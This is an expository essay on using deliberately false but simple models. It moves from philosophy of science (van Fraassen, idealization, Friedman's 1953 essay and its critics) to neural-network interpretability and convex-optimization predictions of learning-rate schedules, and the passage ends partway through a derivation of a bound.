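# Using false but simple models to understand neural networks

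## Accepting a model without believing it

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by training on data. People who want to understand a network rarely work with all of these numbers. They build a simplified model of the network, or of how it learned, that leaves some things out and deliberately gets others wrong. Philosophers of science have long argued about such models in physics, biology and economics, especially about whether someone who relies on a model has any reason to think it is true.

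To forecast how far a network's error will fall over another week of training, a researcher might derive a formula by assuming that the error, plotted against the network's adjustable numbers, forms a single smooth bowl. She knows it doesn't, but the formula's curve still lies close to the one she measures. She may simply keep using the formula to plan training runs. Or she may decide that the error must be bowl-shaped after all and start relying on other consequences of that assumption, for instance that no training run can get stuck in a bad spot. She would then be concluding much more from the same evidence.

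### The parts of a network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of deep learning: a network, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input, such as an image or a piece of text, and θ stands for the parameters, also called weights. Each layer of the network combines a list of numbers in a simple way set by the parameters and passes on a new list. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they depend on the input even after training has fixed the parameters.

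The objective, or loss, is a single number L(θ) that measures how badly the network's outputs match the data. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here the gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The rule repeatedly moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The technical name for the bowl assumption is convexity. If a loss is convex, its value halfway between two parameter settings never exceeds the average of its values at those settings. Even a tiny two-layer network can violate this. If a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, its squared-error loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 1 at (0, 0), which is halfway between them.

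### Van Fraassen's distinction

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defined the researcher's more modest option precisely in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He called a theory empirically adequate if everything it claims about observable things and events is true. In his sense, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it, which involves using its terms to approach new phenomena and betting that it can account for them. Belief in the rest of the theory is optional. In *Constructive Empiricism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on van Fraassen's view of that name, Chad Mohler and Bradley Monton point out that someone who merely accepts a theory can talk just like a believer, answering questions and giving explanations in the theory's terms.

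In his draft chapter *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), John Norton notes that a theory of mass may allow any positive real number, but a balance gives only rational numbers such as 3.14. Van Fraassen would have us take the claim about real numbers literally but believe only the part that a balance can measure.

The literal reading separates him from traditional instrumentalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, they held that statements about unobservable things have no literal meaning and are only tools for prediction. Many people now use "instrumentalism" more loosely, for the view that we should judge a model by how well it serves prediction or some other purpose, whether or not its assumptions are true. This looser sense is the useful one for neural networks. Milton Friedman defended the same view for economics in a famous essay.

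Van Fraassen's definitions need some adjustment to fit this case. His cautious scientist neither believes nor disbelieves a theory's claims about things we can't observe, whereas the researcher with the bowl knows that her assumption is false. Her formula probably isn't empirically adequate either, because most simplified models get something measurable wrong. Healey raised this second problem against van Fraassen, pointing out that physicists accept plenty of theories that they know fail somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on van Fraassen's behalf that acceptance comes in degrees. A scientist can mostly accept a theory if she thinks that most of the relevant phenomena fit it and is fairly committed to using it. That seems right for networks too, but a researcher who says she accepts a model then needs to specify for which measurements, how closely, and on what inputs.

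### What realists answer

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are true, or approximately true, about both observable and unobservable things. Their main argument, from Hilary Putnam, is that the success of these theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Van Fraassen's Darwinian reply is that theories compete and scientists drop the ones that predict badly, so we should expect the surviving theories to predict well whether or not they are true. This explains why our theories are successful as a group, but it is less satisfying when we ask why a particular theory works. A realist can say that the theory works because of what it got right about unobservable things.

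A more damaging objection is that success may be a poor sign of truth if true theories are rare among the candidates, and nobody knows how rare they are. Medical tests can have the same problem, which depends on the base rate of the disease. Suppose a test never misses a disease but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand is ill, testing a thousand people produces one true positive and about a hundred false ones, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1% chance of being ill.

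Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts Putnam's reasoning to this field to support treating the entities in a good explanation as real. The base-rate objection applies here too, but here researchers can estimate the rate of false alarms by running a method where there is nothing to find. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) cite work by Heap and colleagues in which automated scores, meant to show that a verbal description fits part of a network, were high even on random structure, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence for anything.

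Many realists have narrowed their claim. Some believe only in the parts of a theory that produce its novel predictions. Others, the entity realists, believe in an unobservable thing once they can manipulate it to change something else. Both versions apply fairly well to neural networks. The second corresponds to interventions, in which a researcher changes an internal part of the network and observes what follows.

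### Nothing is hidden, and much is in doubt

Van Fraassen counted something as observable only if unaided human senses could detect it. A planet qualifies because we could see it from close by, but a virus doesn't because we only ever see an image produced by a microscope. Critics found this distinction arbitrary. Paul Churchland imagined creatures born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, for whom viruses would presumably be observable.

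A line between what the unaided eye can and can't see would be useless for neural networks, since nobody sees an activation without a computer. It would also ignore how unusually observable networks are. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and they attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. A physicist in 1900 could doubt that atoms existed, but nobody doubts that the four-thousandth activation in layer twelve exists, or what its value was. The doubt is about higher-level descriptions of these numbers, such as the claim that a certain pattern of activations represents honesty or that a group of layers carries out long division.

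Features are the standard example. Joshi and colleagues define a feature geometrically, as a subspace (in the simplest case, a single direction) of a space that researchers compute from a layer's activations, and leave open whether the subspace means anything. Most people mean more by the word. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a feature as a correspondence between something inside the network and some condition outside it, which the network uses to do its task. So someone who calls a direction "the part-of-speech feature" claims that it carries information about parts of speech and that the network uses this information.

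One of these claims can be true when another is false. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a network's activations. On the activations of BERT, an early language model, linear probes identify parts of speech with more than 97% accuracy. But as Joshi and colleagues recount, Hewitt and Liang showed that probes can also reach high accuracy on randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues found that the ease of extracting a property did not correspond to its importance for the network's own task. Researchers could see every number throughout, but the probes didn't establish whether BERT used the information. A researcher can accept the probe as a predictor without settling that question. Joshi and colleagues extend the same van Fraassen-style reading to sparse features.

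In practice, researchers move from accepting a model to believing it without saying so. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of neural networks and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. That figure is rough, because they had to infer the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some writers may use out of habit.

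The usual name for how closely a simplified model agrees with its network is faithfulness. It means little until someone states the inputs and the measure. For a model g of a network f that sorts things into classes, a natural choice is the share of inputs, drawn from some stated source, on which g(x) = f(x). One could also ask for agreement on internal activations, or on what happens after an intervention, and a model may do well by one of these standards and badly by another. (Joshi and colleagues use "ontological faithfulness" for something stronger, a match with the structure that is really there.)

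Faithfulness on a sample is also weaker than empirical adequacy, which requires a model to fit all actual phenomena, including those nobody has observed yet. The philosopher Gideon Rosen observed that a scientist's evidence can't favour "this theory fits everything observable" over "this theory fits everything observed so far". This is mostly a sceptic's puzzle in physics, but it comes up constantly with neural networks because users keep supplying new kinds of input, which researchers call distribution shift. Probes that worked on the original data fail on the new inputs, and edits to a network's stored facts revert when someone paraphrases the question.

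### Two reasons to say something false

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory. Two of the three kinds matter most for neural networks.

A Galilean idealization makes a problem tractable, and its user expects to remove it later. The name comes from Ernan McMullin, whose account *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarises: such distortions are harmless as long as better science can, at least in principle, replace them. A physicist first treats a pendulum as free of friction and then adds a term for air resistance. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, ignores the forces between molecules. The virial equation puts them back term by term,

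pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

and anyone who wants more precision can keep adding terms.

A minimal model keeps its distortion permanently, because it is meant to include only what makes a difference to the phenomenon. For example, population geneticists treat a species as infinitely large to remove genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes survive. They don't plan to restore the real population size, because they want to know what the other forces do on their own.

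The same assumption can serve as a Galilean idealization or as part of a minimal model. A theorist who treats a network's layers as infinitely wide may intend to add corrections for finite width, or may think that width beyond a certain point makes no difference to the question. These intentions call for different checks. A Galilean idealizer needs some account of how the corrections would work. Someone with a minimal model needs evidence that the omitted factor is irrelevant, and the obvious test is to restore it and see whether the predictions change. Full restoration is often impossible, but Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that philosophers have set the standard for such checks too high, and that partial steps towards a more realistic description can also justify using an idealized one.

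### Whether the falsehood itself helps

Catherine Elgin thinks even this understates the value of idealization. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin 2022) argues that some models give understanding because they are inaccurate, whereas most people would say they do so despite being inaccurate. One of her examples is a drop of water about to break away from a tap. Physicists treat the water near the breaking point as a vertical line and leave out gravity, which makes the equations solvable. They also learn that gravity, though present, doesn't matter there, and that quite different liquids take the same shape as they break. A complete calculation for one tap and one liquid, if anyone could do it, would contain so much detail that the common pattern would be hard to see. Scientists still use pV = nRT for the same reason, although they have the virial equation.

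The opposing view is that only a model's true implications explain anything. Michael Strevens holds that an idealization picks out factors that make no difference, so a reader who understands the ideal gas law never takes it to assert anything false about molecules. Kareem Khalifa gives idealizations a supporting role, in helping people reach an approximately true explanation. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, answers that the false assumption has content of its own. For example, game theorists who explain cooperation assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Real inheritance doesn't work that way, but by assuming it does, they convey that the real mechanism doesn't disturb the pattern.

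This dispute makes less difference to someone studying networks than one might expect. Potochnik separates the idealization (gases consist of point particles that exert no forces on each other) from the idealized representation that it makes possible (the gas law), and requires only the representation to be approximately true. Strevens and Khalifa require accuracy in much the same place. On either view, the researcher who models the loss as a bowl may keep her false assumption, but she must show that the predicted loss curve is close to the real one. She also can't assume that a model that succeeds on one question will succeed on another. Elgin says explicitly that an inaccuracy that aids understanding for one purpose may mislead for another: economists can treat car buyers as perfectly rational when they study the whole market, but the same assumption would leave out what a psychologist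 needs to study if she wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars.

### A flawed model or a flawed network

Philosophers of physics worry about one kind of failure, in which the model is wrong about its target. The target itself, such as a gas, can't be defective because it isn't supposed to do anything. A neural network is supposed to perform a task, and it may perform it badly. If the bowl formula becomes inaccurate, the researcher has a poor forecast, but the network is no worse than before. The simplified model can also predict well while the network has a fault that the model leaves out.

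Suppose a network classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, and a simplified model of it uses only the lesion's border and colour. The two agree on 980 of 1,000 test photographs. All 20 disagreements are among the 40 photographs in which a doctor has laid a ruler beside the lesion, where the network answers "malignant" whatever the lesion looks like. The model is fine for predicting how many cases the network will flag next month, but dangerous for deciding whether to trust the network with patients, because it leaves out the effect of the ruler. Its faithfulness is 98% overall but only 50% on the photographs with rulers. If the test set happened to contain no rulers, measured faithfulness would be 100% and the test would not reveal the fault.

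## Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions and the replies to it

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether accurate predictions excuse false assumptions. Most of the argument goes back to Milton Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), often called F53. He wrote it while other economists were attacking the standard theory of the firm, which assumes that firms try to maximize profit. The economist Mark Blaug recounts in *The debate over F53 after fifty years* (2009) that the critics used surveys to show that businessmen don't work out marginal costs and benefits (what one more unit of output would cost and bring in), although the theory seems to require it. Friedman didn't dispute the surveys, but he thought that asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful for testing economics as asking very old people for the secret of long life.

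### The argument

Friedman argues that positive economics, the study of how the economy is rather than how it ought to be, aims to predict things that nobody has observed yet. He infers that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions come true. He adds two qualifications that critics sometimes forget. The predictions must be about the kind of phenomenon that the hypothesis is supposed to explain, and economists should compare its errors with those of its rivals. Infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations, so economists can't choose between them by prediction alone. They also look for simplicity and for hypotheses that cover many phenomena, though he admits that the choice remains somewhat arbitrary.

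Friedman goes on to argue that an important hypothesis explains a lot with a little. It picks out a few factors and ignores the rest, so it is bound to be false as a description. He concludes, in the essay's most notorious line, that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He adds in a footnote that the converse doesn't hold, so making a theory's assumptions less realistic isn't enough to improve it.

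Friedman answers the objection that economists could at least choose assumptions fairly close to the truth, in what is probably the best part of his essay. A completely realistic theory of the wheat market, he says, would have to include the colour of every trader's eyes. Everyone would leave out eye colour and keep costs, because costs make more difference to what firms do. But economists can only learn this by checking how much their predictions improve when they include each factor. They therefore need predictions to decide whether their assumptions are realistic enough.

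Friedman gives several examples of false assumptions that predict well. Suppose each leaf on a tree deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move wherever it liked. We would expect leaves to be denser on the sunny side, but less so if something shaded that side, and this is roughly what we see. We could also predict an expert billiard player's shots quite well by assuming that he solves the equations of motion in his head. Nobody thinks he does, but he wouldn't be an expert if his shots were very different from the ones the equations give. Friedman treats firms in the same way. Those that stray too far from maximising their profit tend to lose money and close, so the survivors behave roughly as if they had done the calculations, whatever their managers say in surveys. An economist can therefore accept the theory, roughly in van Fraassen's sense,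 without believing it.

### A ten-metre fall

Friedman's main physical example is a falling body. Near the ground, a body that starts from rest in a vacuum falls a distance s in time t, where

s = ½gt²

and g is about 9.81 metres per second squared. A 10-metre fall therefore takes

t = √(2s/g) = √(20/9.81) ≈ 1.43 seconds

Nothing about the body appears in the formula, so it gives the same time for a steel ball and a feather. A steel ball five centimetres across does take about 1.43 seconds, but a feather might take ten.

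Friedman argues that we can't test the formula just by checking its assumption that there is no air. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and it makes no sense to ask whether 15 is close to zero until we say what we are dropping. It is close enough for the ball but not for the feather. The formula is also less accurate for a ball that falls from 30,000 feet to 20,000 feet than for one that falls off a roof, even though the air is much thinner at that height. He concludes that economists and physicists have to find out where a formula works, and that a statement of where it works is an essential part of the hypothesis.

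But s = ½gt² is no help in writing that statement. We could drop a hundred objects and keep a list of the successes, and we would still have to guess about the next object. With a theory of air resistance we can do better. For bodies like these, the drag force is roughly ½ρCAv², where ρ is the density of the air, A is the area that the body presents to it, v is the speed and C is a number that depends on the shape. The body speeds up until the drag balances its weight mg, which happens at the terminal speed

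v_T = √(2mg/(ρCA))

Solving the equation of motion gives the time of the fall:

t = (v_T/g) · arcosh(exp(gs/v_T²))

If the terminal speed is high, this is close to

t ≈ √(2s/g) · (1 + gs/(6v_T²))

which is the vacuum formula multiplied by a correction. The vacuum formula is therefore accurate when gs/v_T² is small, which means that the body lands long before it gets near its terminal speed. The steel ball weighs about half a kilogram and has a terminal speed of roughly 95 metres per second, so the air delays it by only about 0.003 seconds. For a feather that drifts down at one metre per second, the full equation gives 10.1 seconds. The same theory explains the ball at high altitude. The vacuum formula gives 25 seconds for the 10,000-foot fall, but with drag it takes about 31 seconds, because even in air less than half as dense as at sea level the ball has time to approach its terminal speed.

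Friedman knew that physicists had a theory of drag, and he replied that using it isn't always worth the trouble. That is true for a steel ball, whose fall we can time well enough without it. He also claimed that the vacuum assumption is false for a feather because the vacuum formula fails for one, and that it is a mistake to use the assumption to work out where the formula holds. But we can do this for a feather by weighing it, measuring its area and predicting, before anyone drops it, that the formula will fail. Friedman could reply that the theory of drag had to pass predictive tests of its own. It did, and although those tests didn't include this feather, we can extend their results to it because we know what the vacuum formula leaves out.

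### Several meanings of "unrealistic"

The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied to Friedman in 1963 that "unrealistic" can mean at least three things. An assumption may leave something out, as every statement does. It may describe a pure case that doesn't exist, such as a vacuum or a perfectly elastic ball, and physicists have good ways of using laws about pure cases. Or it may be false, or very unlikely given the evidence. Friedman's joke about the traders' eyes only shows that omissions are harmless, whereas the surveys suggested that the theory of the firm was false about how businessmen decide. Nagel agreed with Friedman that economists may use unrealistic assumptions, but he didn't think Friedman's argument had shown this.

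The philosopher Uskali Mäki makes a similar complaint in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*. Economists can't tell the whole truth about wheat traders and have to leave out details such as eye colour, but this doesn't entitle them to say false things about what they do include. The claim that traders try to maximise their profits is still either true or false, however much else the theory leaves out.

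Paul Samuelson, commenting in the same year, named Friedman's doctrine the "F-twist" and distinguished a weaker version, in which false assumptions don't matter if the predictions are good enough, from a stronger one, in which they are a merit. He argued, roughly, that because every theory implies itself, a false theory must have at least one false consequence. Economists who have confirmed some of the theory's consequences have evidence for those, but the false ones remain a defect that they should remove when they can. For example, the vacuum formula's error about feathers is still a defect even though the formula works for steel balls.

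This seems decisive against the stronger version. The weaker one is harder to refute, because Friedman only asked for accurate predictions about a certain class of phenomena. The economist Fritz Machlup also objected in 1964 that a theory reduced to its confirmed consequences would only restate the evidence, so it couldn't explain it. In practice, economists can discard the consequences they know to be false, but they mostly want a theory for the ones they haven't checked yet. Samuelson's argument shows that a false theory must have false consequences, but it doesn't help identify them.

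### What an assumption is for

The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought the F-twist came from treating all assumptions alike. *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981) distinguishes three kinds. Negligibility assumptions state that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon, domain assumptions specify where the theory applies, and heuristic assumptions make a theory easier to develop.

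The same sentence can express any of them. When an economist assumes that the government balances its budget, she may mean that a deficit would make no real difference to what she wants to predict. She may mean that her theory covers only countries with balanced budgets. Or she may be starting with an easy case before she adds deficits. The assumption that there is no air is ambiguous in the same way:

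| Kind of assumption | What "there is no air" amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Air makes too little difference to matter for this fall | The measured time is noticeably different from 1.43 seconds |
| Domain | The formula applies only to falls without air | No fall through air could, since the formula doesn't cover it |
| Heuristic | Leave out the air for now and add it later | The times are still wrong after the physicist adds the air |

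Friedman's claim that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions holds up poorly for negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions alike. If the formula for falling in a vacuum works for a steel ball, the negligibility assumption is true, because the assumption is that air has a negligible effect, not that there is no air. An unrealistic domain assumption makes a theory less significant, since the theory then applies to hardly anything. A heuristic assumption is a temporary step in developing a theory, so we learn little about the finished theory from the fact that the assumption is false.

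Musgrave also noticed that theorists can move from one row to another. They may first claim that a factor is negligible, then, after a failed test, say they meant the theory only for cases without it. They can nearly always do this because, as Caamaño Alegre points out in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, testing a theoretical law requires auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction can always be blamed on one of them. This change may be honest, but the theory now covers fewer cases, and its defenders ought to admit that.

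Mäki builds on this scheme and finds a flaw in Friedman's comparison between physics and economics. The vacuum assumption removes a factor that the physicist doesn't want to study, whereas the assumption that firms maximise profit introduces the factor that the economist does want to study. In economics, the counterpart of the vacuum would be the assumption that no other motive, such as fairness or reputation, has any influence, and the counterpart of gravity would be profit-seeking. A physicist who is wrong about the air can still be right about gravity, but if businessmen don't seek maximum profit at all, the economist's theory is wrong about its central cause. The falling ball is therefore a weaker reply to the surveys than Friedman thought. He can still argue that bankruptcy weeds out firms that behave differently, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

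### Why look under the hood?

In "Why Look Under the Hood?" (1992), the philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts Friedman's goal for the sake of argument. He supposes that all we want from a used car is that it drive safely, economically and comfortably. By Friedman's reasoning, a road test is then the only relevant test, and nothing we might find under the hood matters. But nobody should buy a car that way, because a road test covers only a few miles, and we inspect the engine to judge how the car will do on later journeys. If we could test the car in advance on every journey we would ever make in it, the state of the engine wouldn't matter. We also need to know about the parts to repair the car if it breaks down.

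We want a theory's predictions most where we don't already know the answer. Suppose someone covers Friedman's billiard table with a much slower cloth and tells the player exactly how slow it is. If he solved equations, he could put in the new number and play as well as before. If he learned by practice, he will leave his shots short for a while. Both accounts predict the same play on the old cloth, so more games there wouldn't tell us which was right. We expect him to struggle on the new one because we know something about how people learn billiards.

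Friedman thought that when economists use a hypothesis for a new purpose, its success in one area should give us more confidence in it in another, depending on how closely related we judge the two to be. This is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to Hausman, since we can hardly judge whether a slow cloth is like a fast one for the billiard player without some idea of what he is doing. Leo Breiman carried a similar debate into machine learning in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He urged statisticians to judge algorithms by their predictive accuracy rather than by whether they describe the process that produced the data.

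In economics, the new conditions are often the result of a policy that someone chose with the help of the model. Robert Lucas made this point in 1976 about the large statistical models that governments used for planning. The relation between inflation and unemployment was one of his examples, and a simple version with invented numbers is enough to see the problem. Suppose that unemployment u depends on inflation π and on the inflation that people expect, πᵉ, both in per cent:

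u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

For years, inflation has varied between 0% and 4%, and everyone has expected 2%. In the records, unemployment is 6% when inflation is 0% and 4% when inflation is 4%. An economist who has only these records will fit the line

u = 6 − 0.5π

and it will fit perfectly. If the government now wants 2% unemployment, the line recommends 8% inflation. At first this may work. But once people expect 8%, unemployment goes back to 5%, and the country is left with high inflation.

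More data from the earlier years wouldn't have helped, because the line already fit those years. It depended on an expectation that the model left out and that the policy changed. Friedman had made much the same argument about inflation and unemployment in 1968. Lucas wanted economists to build models on things that should stay the same when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. He wasn't asking for realism in general, and his own models describe extremely artificial economies. So a model may be false in most respects and still be safe for choosing a policy, as long as it is right about what the policy won't change.

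### Models that change colour

Friedman at least required a model to have a record of good predictions. Many models in economics and finance have no such record, and Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, argues that people use Friedman's defence for these too. *Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny.

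A chameleon usually starts as what Pfleiderer calls a bookshelf model, which is fine as long as nobody applies it to the real world. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage in which Pfleiderer imagines an author, Q, who builds a model from terms that seem to refer to real things and assumptions that aren't quite silly enough to dismiss. Q may only want to see what follows from them. But once Q has derived some result X, other people write that Q has shown X, without mentioning the assumptions. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, they reply that every model has unrealistic ones, or that we should take X seriously until somebody refutes it with data. They use the model as a finding about the economy but call it only a model when someone wants to check it.

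One of his examples is "Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks", by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz. A bank with high leverage funds itself mostly with borrowed money, including its customers' deposits. DeAngelo and Stulz assume that customers will pay extra for safe deposits that they can withdraw at any time, and that banks can protect themselves against the risk in their assets. They leave out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. Under these assumptions, banks should borrow heavily. But the title refers to banks in general, and the omissions include some of the main reasons why regulators worry about bank debt.

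Pfleiderer doesn't think economists have to wait for a decisive statistical test in such cases, since one may never come. They already know a lot about banks and can reject a model whose assumptions conflict with what they know. He also warns that anyone free to choose a model's assumptions can work backwards from almost any conclusion, so the existence of a model that implies X is very weak evidence for X.

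Friedman's stated rule doesn't justify a chameleon, since a model that has never predicted anything hasn't passed his test. But Mäki suggests that many economists took from the essay only that unrealistic assumptions are fine, and he finds Friedman himself leaning toward this view. When Friedman dismisses Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition, he complains that economists adopted it because they wanted more realistic assumptions, but he never shows that its predictions were worse.

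### What Friedman meant

Friedman decided early on not to answer critics of the essay, which left scholars to argue over its meaning. Most have read it as a defence of instrumentalism. Lawrence Boland set out this reading in a 1979 article, and later said Friedman had told him the article was "entirely correct".

Mäki thinks that the essay contains no single doctrine and that a realist can find much to use in it. Friedman says that science tries to show that very different phenomena come from a simpler and more fundamental structure, which is an odd thing to say for someone who cares only about predictions. Mäki also distinguishes two uses of "as if". It can describe a real cause as though it acted alone, as when a steel ball falls as if gravity were the only force on it, or it can describe a fictional cause, as when leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight. Mäki's realist version of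 the essay keeps the first use and drops the second. He says that he is rewriting the essay and that the result matches his own views, so his version is better as a proposal for economists than as evidence of what Friedman believed.

Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, tries to keep both examples. He counts 73 uses of the word "assumption" or "assumptions" in the essay and finds that Friedman put quotation marks around about half of them, apparently because he didn't mean assumptions in the ordinary sense. In Hoyningen-Huene's view, Friedman meant something like the ideal types of the sociologist Max Weber, which are deliberately pure cases that nobody expects to find in reality. Perfect competition and perfect monopoly are ideal types of this sort, and an actual industry is a mixture:

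actual industry = α · perfect competition + β · perfect monopoly

Treating an industry as perfectly competitive means setting α to 1 and β to 0, which works for some questions and not for others. Friedman never cites Weber, but he uses the phrase "ideal types", and according to the sociologist Edward Shils he attended a seminar on Weber in Chicago in 1935 or 1936. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes the odd quotation marks easier to understand.

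The most useful part of this reading is its distinction between two ways of being false. In the falling ball example, Friedman simplifies a real factor and leaves out others, and a physicist can put them back one at a time. In the examples of the leaves, the billiard player and the firm, he replaces the real process with a different one that has about the same effect. Hoyningen-Huene finds the same kind of replacement in physics, where the liquid drop model treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of continuous fluid although it consists of separate particles. Physicists use the model without becoming instrumentalists about physics in general, so he doubts that Friedman's examples commit Friedman to instrumentalism. He thinks Friedman was describing how economists work without taking a side on instrumentalism.

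Boland's report is hard to reconcile with either of these alternatives, but the distinction between simplifying a cause and replacing it is useful whatever Friedman meant. Small corrections will not turn the assumption that leaves seek sunlight into plant biology. Anyone who relies on a substitute like this in new conditions needs a reason to think that it will still have the same effect as the real process. For firms, Friedman's reason was that those that don't maximise profits go bankrupt. According to Mäki, Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that economists should in that case develop a theory of the selection process itself. Such a theory might lead them to expect less profit-maximising from firms that the government protects from competition.

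### What is left on each side

Near the end of the essay, Friedman says he expects economists to predict fairly well how a permanent increase in the cigarette tax would affect prices if they treat American cigarette companies as perfect competitors selling identical products. This is plausible, though he offers no data for it. During the Second World War, the government controlled cigarette prices while the companies' costs presumably rose. Perfect competitors would have cut their output, but the companies increased it substantially. Friedman attributes this to their desire to protect their brands and market shares, helped by a wartime tax on excess profits that shifted much of the expense to the government.

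Friedman adds that economists would doubtless have realised beforehand that the competitive model was the wrong one for wartime. He is probably right, but they couldn't have learned this from the model's success with taxes. They would have had to know something about cigarette companies that the model leaves out, and work out that it would matter more under price controls. This is what Hausman means by looking under the hood, and Friedman seems to take it for granted when he discusses a real industry.

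The example also supports Friedman's complaint about his critics. The companies cared about their brands in peacetime too, but an economist forecasting the effect of a tax could ignore this. A critic who objects that Chesterfields and Marlboros aren't identical is right, but she gives the forecaster no reason to change anything until she names a prediction that fails because the model treats them as identical, as someone could have done for wartime output.

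## Predicting training as if the loss were convex

Since 2025, several groups have used theorems about convex (bowl-shaped) losses to predict how a language model's loss falls during training and to choose the learning rate, although they know that the model's loss isn't convex.

### Why the loss can't be a bowl

The two-parameter loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² is not convex, and the losses of large networks are not convex for a more general reason. Suppose a trained network has a layer of 1,000 neurons. If we swap two neurons together with all their connections, the network computes the same function, so its loss stays the same. We can put the neurons in any order this way. If the loss were convex, averaging the parameters over every possible order would give a network with a loss no higher than the trained network's. But all 1,000 neurons in the averaged network are identical, so the layer can do no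 more than a single neuron could. Convexity would therefore imply that no layer needs more than one neuron.

*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) states that classical convex theory gives no guidance on how to vary the learning rate when training a neural network.

### Learning-rate schedules

In practice, researchers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of data. They also change the learning rate as training goes on:

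θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γη_t g_t

Here g_t is the estimated gradient, the base learning rate γ sets the overall scale, and the schedule η₁, η₂, … sets the shape.

The loss L(x) = |x| shows why the shape of the learning rate schedule matters. Its gradient is +1 or −1 everywhere except at the bottom, so with a constant learning rate of 0.1, every step has length 0.1. A run that starts at x = 1.03 reaches 0.03 after ten steps and then jumps between 0.03 and −0.07 forever. Smaller steps would end closer to the bottom but take longer, so it is better to start with large steps and shrink them at the end.

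Three schedules matter most for a run of T steps:

| Schedule | η_t |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 throughout |
| Cosine | ½(1 + cos(π(t − 1)/T)), which falls smoothly from 1 to almost 0 |
| Constant with cooldown | 1 until step T₀, then a straight line down to almost 0 |

Most real runs also begin with a short warmup, so engineers call the last schedule warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* that the cosine schedule is unsuitable for continued training because its shape depends on the planned length of the run. With WSD, engineers can resume training from the constant stretch. The loss curve under WSD is also unusual, falling slowly for most of the run and then dropping sharply once the cooldown begins.

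Engineers found these schedules mostly by trial and error. According to *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026), a good schedule can reach a much lower loss than any constant learning rate in a similar number of steps, but researchers still know very little about the best shape.

### A bound on the final loss

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, tried to reproduce these patterns with a theorem that Aaron Defazio and colleagues had proved in 2023 for SGD on convex losses. Let θ* be a reference point, such as the minimum nearest to the start, and let D be the distance from the start to θ*. Let G be a cap on the size of the gradients (strictly, on the root of their mean square). After one step, the squared distance to θ* is

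‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖² = ‖θ(t) − θ*‖² − 2γη_t g_t·(θ(t) − θ*) + γ²η_t²‖g_t‖²

The proof applies convexity to the middle term. A convex loss never lies below its tangents, so g_t·(θ(t) − θ*) is on average at least L(θ(t)) − L(θ*). While the loss is high, each step therefore tends to move the parameters closer to θ*, although overshooting, which the last term accounts for, can offset this. The rest of the proof sums these inequalities over the whole run and applies the same reasoning to pairs of points that the run visits.

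The result is a limit on the expected loss after the last step. It looks complicated in its original form, but Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, found a rearrangement that makes it easier to read. With the same cap G at every step, it becomes

E[L(θ(T))] − L(θ*) ≤ D²/(2γS) + γG²N/2

where

S = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

N = η_T + Σ η_t²/(η_{t+1} + … + η_T), summing over t from 1 to T − 1

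The first term, which depends on distance, shrinks as the learning rate rises, while the second, which depends on noise, grows. Each step adds to N its squared learning rate divided by the sum of the learning rates still to come. A large step near the end therefore raises the bound a lot, because few steps remain to correct it. The best γ balances the two terms and gives a bound of DG√(N/S).

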